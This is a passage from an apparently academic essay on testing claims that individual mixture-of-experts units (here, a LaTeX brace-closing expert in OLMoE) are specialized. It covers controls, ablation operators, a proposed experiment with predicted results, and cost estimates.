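The last two rows differ only in "part of" and "the", but their claims are very different. Joshi and colleagues list moving from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a common error in the field, because other circuits can often produce the same behaviour. Most current models run at least eight experts on each token, so a claim that one expert is the whole mechanism will almost always be false.

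Pruning can be justified without the table, since it requires only a measured result for the whole set of deleted experts. Steering requires evidence that boosting an expert works on new prompts. No row covers this, because an expert can produce a behaviour when boosted without normally being used for it.

### The error each requirement prevents

Fixing the hypothesis in advance guards against chance findings. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so if none of them affected closing brackets, testing them all at the 5 per cent level would still produce about 51 apparent bracket experts. Being free to choose among methods causes the same problem even with a single expert. Three operators, four measures and two corpora give 24 possible tests. If these were independent, an expert with no effect on brackets would have a 71 per cent chance of passing at least one. They aren't independent, so the true chance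 is lower, but it would still be well above 5 per cent.

Testing a label on held-out data shows whether it fits only the examples that suggested it. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, 11 of the 20 snippets used to label expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE contained "i.e.", and the resulting label was about completing common abbreviations. On new snippets, the label matched only 3 of 10 positive cases, because the expert also completes ordinary words and web addresses.

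Controls must match the expert in how often it runs and the size of its output, since otherwise an experiment may measure only how active the expert is. The choice of control can also change the result. Shi and colleagues found that knocking out a circuit for completing Python documentation did more damage than knocking out random circuits drawn from the rest of the model, but not significantly more than knocking out random circuits drawn from the whole model, which could share some of its connections.

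Measuring off-target effects keeps researchers from mistaking an expert needed for everything for a specialist. Using several operators guards against artefacts like the one in GPT-2. Removing experts jointly keeps researchers from concluding that an expert has no role when another expert could perform the same function.

Removing an expert may spoil an answer only because the expert kept the residual stream at a normal size. Restoring the expert's output in a corrupted run can rule this out if it recovers the answer better than output copied from an unrelated prompt does. Lu and colleagues used this control for expert 69 in Qwen3.

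An adequate test reports effect sizes with intervals, so that researchers don't treat "not significant" as "no effect". Two of Shi and colleagues' tests pass a circuit if it shows no significant departure from the ideal, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often bad circuits pass this way. To show that an effect is negligible, an experimenter has to name the smallest effect that would matter and show that the whole interval lies below it.

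### A proposed test of the LaTeX expert

Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE is a good candidate for a full test. It has a perfect label score, but *The Expert Strikes Back* reports no ablation of it. The label is also in doubt because, according to the paper, the expert promotes tokens that extend nested expressions as well as tokens that close them. The test described here is a proposal, and all the results given for it are predictions.

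The label came from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The test should use other sources, such as LaTeX from recent physics papers and mathematical markup from Wikipedia. Half the documents would serve to choose controls and estimate how much the results vary. The experimenter would then register the hypotheses, measures and thresholds, and use the other half once. It would include 2,000 token positions from each of five groups:

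| Group | Example | What a large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brace in LaTeX | `x^{H` followed by `}` | The label may be right |
| LaTeX with no closing brace next | `x^H` followed by `+` | The expert continues LaTeX in general |
| Closing brace in computer code | The end of a function in C | The expert closes braces anywhere |
| Closing mark in prose | The end of a parenthesis or quotation | The expert closes anything that is open |
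| Ordinary prose | A newspaper sentence | The expert is generally useful |

In the first two groups, the same symbol should come just before the predicted token, as H does in the examples. Otherwise the test might detect only a response to certain letters.

The main measure would be the rise in loss on the correct next token. Closing braces are often easy to predict, so the loss may barely move even if the expert contributes a lot. A second measure would be the change in log-odds, which remains sensitive when the probability is close to 1. If the probability of a brace falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the loss rises by only 0.009 nats but the log-odds fall by 2.3. The experimenter could also remove the expert while the model generates a whole passage, then count the expressions with unbalanced braces.

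At each position where the router selects expert 17, the experimenter would apply four operators:

- Zeroing its output.
- Masking it with rerouting, with the routing weights left on the scale OLMoE used in training.
- Replacing its output with its average over LaTeX tokens that no closing brace follows, which would keep its general LaTeX content and remove whatever is particular to closing.
- Putting another expert's output in its slot at expert 17's own weight, which tests whether another expert could do the job if the router chose it.

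The experimenter would use the first half of the documents to choose the substitute expert, because picking the best of 56 unselected experts on the test data would favor one that did well there by chance. The control for zeroing an expert would be to zero another expert that runs on the same token and whose weighted output is closest in length to that of the first.

Because layer 15 is the last layer, changing an expert's output at one token affects only the prediction at that token. The experimenter can run the model once, save the vectors at the last layer, and calculate the exact result of any removal. Eight experts run on each token, so the experimenter can test all 256 combinations of kept and removed experts. These include removing expert 17 with any of the others, and restoring it alone after removing all eight.

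Redundancy may also come from earlier layers. According to their labels, expert 5 in layer 9 and experts 23 and 47 in layer 11 handle LaTeX syntax, and expert 55 in layer 13 handles mathematical delimiters. The experimenter should remove these four together, first without expert 17 and then with it, and compare the damage with that from removing 100 other sets of experts in the same layers, matched for use and output length.

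To test the mechanism, the experimenter can use pairs of prompts with one open brace and with two. Only the prompt with two should lead to the double-brace token `}}`. Let *S* be the log-odds of `}}` over a single brace. The experimenter would copy expert 17's weighted output from the two-brace prompt, *s*, into the one-brace prompt, *b*, and calculate

$$\text{share} = \frac{S(b \leftarrow s) - S(b)}{S(s) - S(b)}$$

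If *S* is −2 with one open brace, 3 with two, and −1 after the swap, expert 17 carries a fifth of the difference between the first two values. A share near zero would mean that the expert favours braces but carries no information about how many are open. Similar swaps in earlier layers could identify the components that supply the count.

The test also needs negative controls to show whether it is too lenient. It should never find a distinctive expert in a freshly upcycled model. It also should not confirm the label of expert 10 in OLMoE's layer 15, which is about verbs of achievement and overcoming, because *The Expert Strikes Back* found that this expert also responds to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

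### What the results would look like

"Distinctive" in the table means that expert 17 helps close LaTeX braces in a way other experts can't. "Interchangeable" means that another expert could do the same job if it had expert 17's slot. "Redundant" means that other components already do the same job on the same token. "Misnamed" means that the expert does something, but the label describes it wrongly.

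| Test | Distinctive | Interchangeable | Redundant | Misnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero expert 17 at LaTeX closing braces | Clear damage | Clear damage | Little damage | Varies |
| Fill its slot with the substitute | Damage remains | Damage mostly disappears | Little damage | Varies |
| Remove it with other bracket experts | About the sum of the separate effects | About the sum of the separate effects | Far more than the sum | No more than for matched sets |
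| Restore it alone | Large recovery | Large recovery, which the substitute matches | Large recovery, which other experts match | Recovery no larger at braces than elsewhere |
| Zero it in the other four groups | Little damage | Little damage | Little damage | As much damage as at braces, or more |

The test needs a numerical threshold for "clear damage". When Engmann and colleagues removed the two highest-weighted experts in layer 15, loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.155 nats on average, so a rise of a few hundredths of a nat from removing one expert would not be remarkable. A reasonable threshold is 0.05 nats more than the matched control. The whole confidence interval should lie above this threshold for "clear damage" and below it for "little damage". If the differences between expert 17 and its control have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, 2,000 independent positions give an interval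 of about ±0.02 nats. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the experimenter should calculate the interval by resampling whole documents.

Only the substitution and restoration tests distinguish the first two outcomes, so ordinary ablation can't establish that an expert is distinctive. If expert 17 is redundant, the claim may still be true of a family of experts. If the label is wrong, the experimenter should be able to use the five groups to find a better one, which would then need a test on new documents. Mixed results are also likely. For example, the substitute might undo half the damage, and the experimenter should then report the proportion rather than force the expert into a category. If no test has an effect, even joint removal, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't need the expert for closing braces, provided the intervals are narrow.

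### The cost

Testing this expert would take little computing time. With 500 tokens of context for each of the 10,000 positions, one pass covers 5 million tokens, which a modern graphics processor can run through a model of OLMoE's size in minutes. The matched sets in earlier layers need about a hundred more passes, which would take several hours. Salomone and colleagues' whole study of the much larger Command A+ took less than 30 hours on one high-end Nvidia processor. Choosing the positions and checking them by hand would probably take longer than running the experiment.

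Testing each of Kimi K3's more than 82,000 experts would take a single processor more than nine years at one hour per expert. Testing every pair would take far longer, since there are about 3.4 billion pairs. Experts in earlier layers also take more computation to test because the experimenter has to rerun all the layers after them. Mueller and colleagues describe gradient-based approximations that estimate the effect of every component in a few passes. These are not always accurate, but they could help researchers choose a few hundred experts for full tests.

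### Would this standard reject true claims?

Requiring an expert to pass every test would probably reject many experts that really are specialized. If a specialized expert has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it will pass all eight only 43 per cent of the time. A better approach is to choose one primary test for each claim, collect enough data to make it reliable, and use the other tests to decide which claim the evidence supports.

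Shi and colleagues' results show that an ideal standard can be hard to meet. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. Their independence test checks whether the model's performance on an example after the circuit is removed is statistically independent of its original performance. Their minimality test looks for unnecessary connections in the circuit.

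| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that programmers wrote into a model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last four circuits come from trained models. None of them passes every test, but all four reproduce the model's behaviour much better than random circuits of similar size, so a researcher who accepted only perfect scores would have to discard four real discoveries. The failures were still informative. Removing about half of the connections in the circuit for years didn't make it less faithful to the model. The published circuit therefore does reproduce the behaviour, but it includes parts that the task doesn't need.

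Lasy and colleagues' evidence suggests that one expert often covers several unrelated topics. Expert 17, for example, might help with recipes as well as close LaTeX braces. Measuring off-target effects would then show that the expert isn't selective, which anyone deleting it to remove the model's LaTeX would need to know. But this result would count only against the claim that the expert is specialized for LaTeX. The model could still depend on it to close LaTeX braces.
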